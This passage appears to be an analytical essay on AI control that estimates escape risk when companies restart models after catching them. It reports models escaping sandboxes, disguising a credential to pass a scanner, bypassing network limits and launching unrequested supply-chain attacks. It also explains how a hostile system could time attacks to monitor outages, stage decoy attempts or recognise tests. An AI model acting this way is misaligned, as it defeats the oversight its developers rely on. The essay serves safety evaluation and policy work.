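The last row is possible because retraining a system on its failed attempts may teach it which approaches the safeguards can stop. Redwood Research's *Catching AIs red-handed* mentions this danger and gives a simpler version of the calculation. If the company catches 99% of attempts and the other 1% succeed, a system that makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of escaping. If its chance of success instead halves after every catch, its total chance of escaping is about 2%.

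A company might also stop after some catches and not after others. Let g be the probability that a catch leads to a restart with nothing fixed. Only the remaining catches end the deployment, so the ceiling becomes

s / (s + c × (1 − g))

With the same s and c as before, the ceiling is 4.8% if the company always ends the deployment after a catch, 9.1% if it restarts the model unchanged after half of its catches, and 33% if it does so after 90% of them. In the long run, a company that ignores half of its catches is no safer than one whose safeguards catch half as many attempts. If a company never ends the deployment and never fixes anything, a persistent system eventually succeeds.

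### Why researchers assumed that the company would stop

The scoring in Redwood Research's original control research implied that a developer who became confident its model was scheming would be content to withdraw it. Redwood's *Handling schemers if shutdown is not an option* acknowledges this and says that withdrawal now seems rather unlikely. Redwood had been more hopeful in an earlier essay, arguing that catching a model would make the problem obvious, which would make a shutdown until someone had a credible solution far more likely.

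The assumption made more sense in the world that control researchers expected in 2023. They thought a company might deploy a model only if it had both an alignment argument and a control argument. Catching the model in an attack would refute the alignment argument, so the company would have to withdraw the model even if its safeguards had worked perfectly.

They also imagined a regulator who approved each deployment separately. The safety case would include a promise to stop on strong evidence of scheming. To use the model again, the company would have to submit a new application with a new argument that assumed the model was hostile. S would then be an accurate figure for each deployment, because each one would end at the first catch. The 39% would build up over ten deployments, and the regulator could refuse any of them. Without a regulator, a company can restart the model the next day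 and call it the same deployment.

### How a catch can make the next round safer

A company can learn things from a real attempt that a red team can only guess at, such as which weaknesses the model has found and how its copies signal to each other. The company can use the attempt to train its monitors, and can recreate the situation with small changes to provoke more attempts under supervision. Redwood Research therefore suspects the estimated risk may well go down after a catch, even though the company has just learned that its model is hostile.

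In Redwood's example, a company starts with a 25% chance that its model is scheming and a 10% chance that a scheming model would escape, so the overall risk is 2.5%. Then it catches the model. The probability of scheming rises to 100%, but the company investigates, finds that several safeguards would each have stopped the attempt, and improves them further. If the chance of escape falls to 2%, the overall risk is 2%, slightly lower than before.

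This works only if the improvement is large, and the less the company suspected its model before the catch, the larger the improvement has to be. A company that was 25% sure its model was scheming has to make escape four times less likely just to return to its old level of risk, and one that was 10% sure has to make it ten times less likely.

Redwood Research guesses that if a company kept using a known schemer with much the same safeguards, the further risk would be only one to five times the risk it faced before the first catch. If that earlier risk were at the 4.8% ceiling, the further risk would be roughly 5% to 24%. Redwood also thinks that 10 to 1,000 catches would probably give the company enough examples to remove most of the risk of further attacks, for instance by training the model not to make them.

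Collecting those examples may be risky. At 4.8% a round, with no improvement along the way, the total risk is 39% by the tenth catch and more than 99% by the hundredth. The guess is therefore reasonable only if the first few catches help a great deal, or if most of the examples come from tests where a successful attack would do no damage. Redwood expects both. It reports preliminary experiments in which a detector improved substantially after a single real example, but this falls well short of showing that the risk would halve.

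The timing of the first catch also matters. If a system makes at least 1,000 attempts spread evenly over a deployment, and reviewers closely check the first 0.25% of the work, there is a 92% chance that at least one attempt falls in the part they check. A hostile system would have to attack rarely to avoid this. It could also stage a few clumsy attempts to make the safeguards look better than they are, or to draw the company's attention to the wrong ones. Redwood therefore advises companies never to retire their control evaluations completely, even after many catches.

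### Why the company might restart too soon

Many people inside and outside a company would oppose a shutdown. Customers, for example, may have contracts that penalise the company whenever the model is unavailable. Redwood recommends writing an exception into those contracts beforehand, because nobody will have time to renegotiate them during an emergency.

Redwood Research accepts that even a responsible developer might knowingly use a scheming model if its work would greatly reduce the danger from other companies' AI systems. But any developer that wants to restart a deployment can give this reason, and it is hard for outsiders to check.

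The evidence will often be disputable too. Redwood counts something as a catch only if the company is extremely confident that the model acted deliberately. It expects that reaching that confidence would take a huge investigation, which the company could carry out while the model was switched off. A programmer who thinks the model misread its instructions will want to fix them and get back to work. Sometimes the programmer will be right, so the company needs a rule for what happens while people still disagree.

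Control researchers usually measure how much useful work a model does when it behaves well. One defence of this practice, raised in a forum exchange between Cody Rushing and a critic, is that a hostile model that rarely attacks would do the same work as a friendly one the rest of the time. The critic replied that this holds only if repairs after a catch are reliable and have almost no downsides. The critic predicted instead that, a few weeks into internal use, the company would catch its model trying to steal its own weights, and several months of panic would follow. The company would publish what happened, and its opponents would accuse it of seeking favourable regulation. It would retrain the model, ask the outside auditors who had missed the problem to search more thoroughly, and add restrictions that make the model less useful. It would then deploy the model again, and the cycle might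 repeat.

Rushing agreed that it was a good point, and that both the value of the repaired model and the appeal of rare attacks to a hostile model depend on how well the repairs work in practice. Neither Rushing nor the critic seems to have expected the first catch to end the deployment. The critic and the later Redwood essay largely agree on this, but they still disagree about what the repairs require and how good they are.

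### What companies did in 2026

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives the fullest public account of a developer catching a model's misbehavior, making repairs and restarting the deployment. OpenAI had trained a model to work alone for very long periods and allowed limited, monitored use of it inside the company. In one test, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. The benchmark's instructions called for a public post, so the model spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox and then posted publicly. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other participants had already used the idea, and six later record-setting entries cite it. The leak was harmless, but it shows that catching a model after it has acted can be too late to contain the effects.

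In another case, the model disguised a login credential to get it past an automatic scanner. OpenAI paused internal use of the model because of incidents like these. It built new tests from the failures, trained the model to remember its instructions for longer, and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the old situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than the old ones, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor. In one of the missed cases, the model issued a command that would have tried to stop every process it had permission to stop, but the command timed out. OpenAI restored limited access, and several weeks later, on 20 July, it reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards since.

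This is fairly good evidence that a catch can make the next round safer, but weaker evidence about how much safer, because OpenAI had designed the new safeguards around the same failures it replayed. Even without that problem, a small set of cases could not rule out a fairly high miss rate.

The pause that followed the Hugging Face attack was larger. OpenAI stopped its most advanced models in its research clusters from doing any work that involved running code or using tools with internet access. By its own account, it then decided workload by workload what could safely resume. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, it also paused certain frontier training for two weeks, including some for Astra, which it had not yet released. Smaller training work then continued under stricter controls, but larger reinforcement learning runs for future versions of Astra stayed on hold longer. eWeek's *OpenAI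 Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported on 19 August that OpenAI had given no date for resuming the largest run. OpenAI restarted it nine days later, under new safety and security requirements.

It is hard to tell how much of this pause was a response to catching a model. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons for the new safeguards: the attack, and preliminary evidence that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety framework. OpenAI said that Astra took no part in the attack. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) adds that the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development at that level, and that OpenAI had never before paused parts of its development for safety reasons. This advance commitment seems to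 have had some effect, but it concerned what a model can do rather than what the company does when it catches one misbehaving.

OpenAI does not seem to have considered giving up the model. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that, a week before announcing the two-week pause, OpenAI had said it would eventually release Astra. But OpenAI wrote that meeting its new standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Of the new safeguards, monitoring alone takes about 20% more computing power than the work it covers.

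Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's view that its guardrails prevent the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause. Less than two weeks later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. It then resumed the evaluations and most of the training.

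OpenAI paused again in September, after an agent got round a network restriction during training and put questions to an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that training run and said it would also pause other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Later that month it shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). This is the strongest evidence for a real stopping rule, since a bad test result kept a finished model from being released.

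The companies stopped when something went wrong, and in July and August they started again within weeks or a few months. That fits a rule of stopping until something has changed, rather than the rule behind the 4.8%, which allows no second round. Anyone applying the ceiling to a company that behaves like this should add up the rounds and ask for evidence about the repairs.

The record is a poor guide to what would happen after the kind of catch that control researchers worry about most. Several of the incidents happened in training or testing, and none established that a model had lasting hostile aims. The long-horizon model wrote openly in its comments to the user that it was getting around the scanner. Proof that a model was secretly working against its developer might lead to a longer stop. But these pauses mostly affected research and models that were not yet products, and withdrawing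 a model that thousands of businesses used every day would cost far more.

### Commitments and records

A stopping rule is more credible if the company has written down in advance what counts as a catch and what happens while the evidence is in dispute. OpenAI now has a limited rule of this kind. According to eWeek, a flagged process halts if staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the security alert is a false alarm. Stopping is the right default when the evidence is unclear, but this rule halts only the flagged process, while the ceiling requires ending the whole deployment.

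Someone other than the company should also have a say in the restart. Redwood Research would expect a reasonable company that found one of its production models scheming to, at a minimum, disclose this publicly and halt nearly all use of that model and of every other model at least as capable. It would also expect the company to bring one back only if independent experts with no conflict of interest believed that this was the best way for the company to reduce risk. Redwood guesses that companies that deploy known schemers will not be this responsible. OpenAI's account of its long-horizon model describes the company's own tests and its decision to restore access. It mentions no outside approval, although the incidents were less serious than the ones Redwood has in mind.

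A company can drop a written commitment before anyone needs it. Anthropic promised to pause training powerful models if their abilities outgrew its ability to control them, but dropped the promise in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). A contract or a licence condition would be harder to drop than a company policy.

The most useful record would be a public log of every catch, including those that led to no pause. Each entry would give the date, what the company stopped and for how long, what it changed, who approved the restart, and how the repaired system performed against a new red team. Without the catches that led to no pause, nobody can estimate g, and the pauses that companies choose to announce will make it look too low. Drills in which a red team stages a convincing attack without warning the staff on duty would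 also help, by showing whether the staff switch the model off.

Even a short log would be informative. If a company had made ten comparable catches and never restarted without an effective repair, an outsider could say with 95% confidence that g was below about 26%. The ceiling for unrepaired restarts would then be 6.3% instead of 4.8%, plus whatever risk remained in the rounds after a repair.

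## Whether test results carry over to real use

A log of catches comes from real use, while a company's figure for S comes from tests. Suppose a red team causes a simulated catastrophe in 1% of the deployments it attacks. Leaving aside the error from running a limited number of tests, the real risk from a hostile system is at most 1% only if:

- the company uses safeguards at least as good as the ones it tested
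- the test tasks offer at least as good an opportunity for harm as any real task
- the red team attacks at least as well as the deployed system could

A small failure in any of these can matter a great deal, because a hostile system can choose when to act.

### Whether the company uses the safeguards it tested

Suppose an attack succeeds 1% of the time when the monitor is running and every time when it is down, and the monitor is down for 1% of tasks. A system that attacks once, on a randomly chosen task, succeeds with probability 0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 100%, or about 2%, which is about double the risk without outages. If the system can tell when the monitor is down, it will wait for an outage and succeed every time.

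Anthropic (2025) tested a related skill in its model Claude Opus 4. The model planned sabotage extremely badly when reviewers checked its work only occasionally, the condition Anthropic thought most similar to real use. It was somewhat competent when the monitored work was obviously different from the unmonitored work. Gaps in monitoring are therefore most dangerous when they follow a pattern.

OpenAI concluded only after the Hugging Face attack that it should not rely on sandboxes alone. By November 2026, it monitored its most advanced models in most settings inside and outside the company, including every internal deployment that used tools. A test run with the monitor on does not measure safety in the remaining, unmonitored settings.

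One part of a safeguard can also work while another fails. The Israeli news site ynet's *גוגל חושפת מודל AI חדש, אבל לא ממהרת לשחרר אותו לציבור*, citing Reuters and Bloomberg, describes an OpenAI agent that got onto the internet from a supposedly isolated test. A monitor noticed within minutes, but the automatic shut-off failed and the agent continued for more than two hours. A red team that tested only the monitor would have counted this as a success for the safeguard.

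Companies can be wrong about how their tests are set up. In July 2026, Anadolu Agency reported, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations. A malicious software package from one of the models, Claude Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems. According to ynet, Anthropic disclosed another breach in September. It had happened in January, but Anthropic didn't find it until August, after an earlier check had missed it. A company that can take seven months to notice that a test reached real systems could probably also be slow to notice that a monitor covers less work than it should.

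The tests therefore carry their own risk, which S does not include. If each of 500 simulated attacks had a 1 in 10,000 chance of reaching a real system, there would be about a 5% chance that at least one would reach it.

### Whether the test tasks are as dangerous as the real ones

Suppose attacks succeed 0.5% of the time on ordinary code and 5% of the time on code that handles passwords, which makes up 1% of the work. A red team that attacks randomly chosen tasks will measure a success rate of about 0.55%. But a hostile system given 1,000 tasks will see about ten that involve passwords, and if it waits for one of them, its chance of success is 5%. The test therefore has to include the most dangerous tasks, even though this makes it less representative of the work.

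Some dangerous tasks look routine. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* gives two examples, both accidents. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty configuration update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost over $460 million. A tester looking for dangerous tasks could easily have missed both changes.

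Models also fail in new ways when they do new kinds of work. When OpenAI let some of its staff use its long-horizon model, the model failed in ways that the company's pre-deployment tests had not captured. Those tests measured the model's spontaneous behavior, but a red team that took its tasks from the same tests would probably have missed the same failures.

### Whether the red team is good enough

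A red team's result depends on how many good ideas for attacks it has. Suppose each idea has a 1 in 1,000 chance of defeating the safeguards completely. A red team that tries 50 ideas has about a 5% chance of finding one that works, while a system that can come up with 5,000 has a 99% chance. The company would probably report, accurately, that every attack it tried had failed, but that result would not show that the safeguards would hold against the system.

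When a system has roughly human ability, the red team can make up for a shortage of ideas with weeks of preparation and repeated attempts. As systems pass human ability, extra time helps less because, as Korbak described, the team may be unable to think of the system's attack.

People can often test an attack in a simulation even if they could not have invented it, so it is reasonable to let AI systems propose attacks. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet, break out of their sandboxes or contact agents they should be isolated from. If these models fail, that is reassuring as long as they did their best and the deployed system is no more capable.

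It is hard to know whether a model did its best in a test. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4 had to do an ordinary task and a secret harmful one without getting caught. When it could reason at length first, it always mentioned the secret task in its written reasoning, which made it easy to catch. Anthropic took this as evidence that the model was bad at hiding its actions. But Anthropic was not highly confident that it had drawn out the model's full ability, and thought better prompts might have noticeably improved the results. A red team that uses such a model as its attacker would face the same uncertainty, and its success rate might be too low to serve as an upper bound.

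### When a system recognises a test

Control evaluations partly avoid the problem of systems that behave well only in tests, because the red team makes the system attack even if it recognises the test. Whether the system recognises the test matters much more when researchers want to know what it would choose to do, such as whether it is hostile or would report a copy of itself.

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, found that awareness of being tested rose from 2% to 20.6% in one experimental training run. Suppose a model misbehaves 5% of the time when it believes a situation is real, and never when it recognises a test:

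| Share of tests the model recognises | Misbehaviour in tests | Misbehaviour in real use |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4.9% | 5% |
| 20.6% | 4.0% | 5% |
| 90% | 0.5% | 5% |

At 20.6% the distortion is fairly small, and researchers could correct for it by dividing the measured rate by the share of tests that the model did not recognise. But they need to know the true share, and they may miss many cases of recognition if they count only those where the model writes down its suspicion. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR doubts that a model needs to write anything down for reasoning as simple as noticing a test.

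Newer models seem more likely to suspect they are being tested. Anthropic noticed warning signs in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 while METR was still reviewing Anthropic's report on Opus 4, and it expected that models might fairly soon be able to deliberately evade many of its alignment tests. The blogger thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, found from Google's safety report that its new model was much more aware of being tested. The evidence on how much this affected the results was mixed.

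According to The Indian Express, OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines say developers should track whether models recognise tests and set thresholds that block further work. This is sensible, but a company under pressure to meet such a threshold might train its model not to mention that it might be in a test. Measured awareness would then fall, but the tests would be no more reliable.

A model can also mistake a real system for a simulation. If it behaves well only when it treats the consequences as real, it could then misbehave on the real system. This is a particular danger in a misconfigured evaluation.

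### An attack rate from a simulation

In September 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that in 29.2% of test runs, GPT-6 Astra, which had not yet been released, completed a supply-chain attack that nobody had asked for. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3%. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with software that others rely on, and here the targets were outside the scope of the model's task. According to The Next Web, the institute ran the whole test in a simulation, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which detect hacking, switched off.

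It would be a mistake to read this as a 29.2% risk of catastrophe. The risk for a real task is

P(opportunity) × P(completed attack | opportunity, no filters) × P(safeguards fail | attack)

and the test measured only the middle factor. Suppose 1 in 1,000 real tasks offered a similar opportunity, and the safeguards stopped 95% of attacks. The risk per task would be 0.001 × 0.292 × 0.05, or about 1 in 68,000. Over 1,000 tasks, the chance of at least one successful attack would be about 1.5%. Without the safeguards it would be 25%. If the opportunity came up only once in 100,000 tasks, the figure with safeguards would be about 0.015%. All these results are consistent with 29.2%, and a successful attack would still not necessarily be a catastrophe.

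The 29.2% figure is also not an upper bound on the middle factor. The institute measured how often the model attacked without being told to, and a red team that trained it to attack might succeed more often. The result is more useful as a comparison between models. Astra completed such attacks more than four times as often as Sol, which is a good reason to want stronger safeguards for Astra.

### Anthropic's reports on sabotage

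Companies know about most of these difficulties when they describe the risk of a model they already use. The most detailed early example of such a description is Anthropic's 2025 pilot report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4. Sabotage here means harmful actions by the model itself that contribute to a later catastrophe.

Anthropic originally planned to argue separately that the model could not cause a catastrophe, that it would not want to, and that someone would stop it. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) explains why none of the three arguments was strong enough. Without monitoring, models could already "do a lot of quite scary things". Bowman was fairly convinced that they had no hidden hostile aims, but he could not rule out that something in a rare conversation would throw a model out of its normal character. He also thought no leading developer had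 all the infrastructure needed for a compelling control argument, partly because of unresolved trade-offs over privacy and response time.

The team instead described nine ways in which sabotage could lead to catastrophe, such as tampering with safety research, stealing the model's own weights and corrupting government decisions. For each, it weighed evidence about the model's abilities, its aims and the chance of detection. Anthropic was least able to rule out the risk that the model might leak the company's secrets to harm it, although this risk was also the furthest from a direct catastrophe.

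In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the overall risk was "very low, but not completely negligible". They could not agree on a precise probability because they did not think the nine pathways were understood well enough. They called the document a risk report because they were not claiming to have met a level of risk set in advance.

The rating is hard to convert into S because the number of tasks it covers is not stated and because it includes evidence that the model is probably not hostile. If "very low" means 1 in 10,000, a 10% chance that the model is hostile implies a 0.1% risk given hostility, while a 1% chance implies a 1% risk given hostility. The same rating could therefore describe safeguards that differ by a factor of ten.

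METR agreed with the conclusion after reading the unredacted report and interviewing staff. An earlier draft of its review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues. Anthropic had addressed many of these by the final version, which lists 3 significant and 9 minor issues. METR's main disagreement was that Opus 4 could be doing a lot of "instinctual" hostile reasoning that never appears in its written reasoning. METR thought this unlikely, given experience with earlier models and Opus 4's limited abilities. It also had to trust that Anthropic had answered many of its questions in good faith.

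The work took about six months and required talking to hundreds of people. Much of its value seems to have been practical. Bowman mentions a file-permissions problem that nobody had been tracking and that turned out to matter for two or three of the nine pathways. A company could run many red-team attacks and still miss such a problem if the attackers never tried the right file.

Anthropic committed to writing similar reports for all future models that advance the frontier. METR (2026) reviewed two versions of the Claude Opus 4.6 report, from February and March 2026. It saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version and got answers to more than two dozen questions. A separate review by METR (2026) examined Anthropic's argument about the catastrophic risk from models that automate research. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic also states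 a judgement in words, though about misuse. It concludes that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers but did not cross the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons.

### What other developers publish

Google DeepMind's argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro has the form of a proof. Its first step is that a model could cause severe harm by scheming only if it were as stealthy as the most skilled people and also understood its own situation. Tests then suggested that Gemini lacked at least one of these abilities. Six outside reviewers, who spent about a day a week on the argument for three months, thought the CrowdStrike and Knight Capital cases undermined the first step, because in each case one bad change did severe damage without stealth. They would also have expected an analysis that quantified the risks, as in other safety-critical industries,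 but DeepMind published none with its argument.

That kind of argument becomes harder to make as models improve. In its 217-page safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, Google could not rule out that the model, without safeguards, was approaching the company's threshold for stealth and situational awareness. Google therefore relies more on safeguards, including a system that monitors its agents, and on an overall judgement of the risk of losing control. thezvi welcomed the extra detail but was frustrated by scores whose meaning was unclear. He thinks overall judgements work if a company has a strong safety culture and fail completely if it does not.

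OpenAI's proposal for safety cases in training covers technical safeguards, rules for approving and overseeing training runs, and investigations of misalignment incidents. OpenAI admits that such cases will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese article on the news site Wallstreetcn, summarises the proposal more fully. Before anyone approves a training run, a second member of staff looks for flaws in the argument, assesses the risk independently and writes a dissent, to which the training team must reply. Several senior leaders then review the case, and any of them can veto the run. The dissent could include a probability, but approval depends on the leaders' judgement rather than on a probability limit.

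thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, welcomed the proposal, but did not think it would amount to a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He also wanted companies to count an attempt as an incident even if a safeguard blocks it or the model strategically gives up. This would help anyone estimating S, because the blocked attempts show how often a system tries and how often the safeguards catch it.

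None of these developers' conclusions is a probability of avoiding catastrophe over a stated deployment, so none of them is a value of S.

Outside assessors may get closer to what happens in real use. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will assess whether OpenAI's training rewarded subversion, whether strong tests elicit it, whether models have attempted it during internal use, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Comparing the test results with the record of internal use would be a fairly direct check on whether the tests carry over. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove information because it is confidential, but not merely because it is unfavourable.

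METR has also assessed several companies together, in a pilot covered by its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. This improved on some earlier arrangements because the companies had no right to approve the report, but METR says the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability.

### Words or numbers

The best argument for verbal ratings is that too little is known to justify a number. Bowman points out that safety cases in other fields often rest on decades of experience with frequency statistics, which AI safety does not have. A figure such as 0.03% would suggest that AI safety had that experience. Verbal ratings also let Anthropic's team publish a conclusion its members agreed on, when they might have spent months arguing over a number. The evidence ranged from test scores to impressions from everyday use, so any single number would have depended heavily on how someone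 chose to combine them.

But describing risk in words hides disagreement as well as uncertainty. In the same review, METR calls the risk "low" in its summary and "very low" in the detailed assessment, and a reader cannot tell whether it meant the two terms to differ. Two directors could approve the same deployment even if one takes "very low" to mean 1 in 100 a month, or about 11% a year, and the other takes it to mean 1 in 10,000 a month, or about 0.1% a year.

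A verbal rating can also stay the same while the risk grows. If each new model doubled the risk, the fifth successor would be 32 times as dangerous as the original, and a company could still rate the risk of every model as "very low". Nobody can add such ratings together or check them against a yearly risk budget, and it is hard to say what would prove one wrong.

Companies could keep rating risk in words and still state how many tasks a rating covers, for how long and with which safeguards, none of which requires an estimate of the risk. They could also report the success rates from their control evaluations, along with the test conditions.

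A team can publish probability estimates without agreeing on a single number. Suppose five authors put the risk of a deployment at 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000, 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. The average is about 1 in 400, and more than 80% of it comes from the highest estimate. Publishing all five estimates would make the disagreement obvious and help the board see whose reasons to ask about first.
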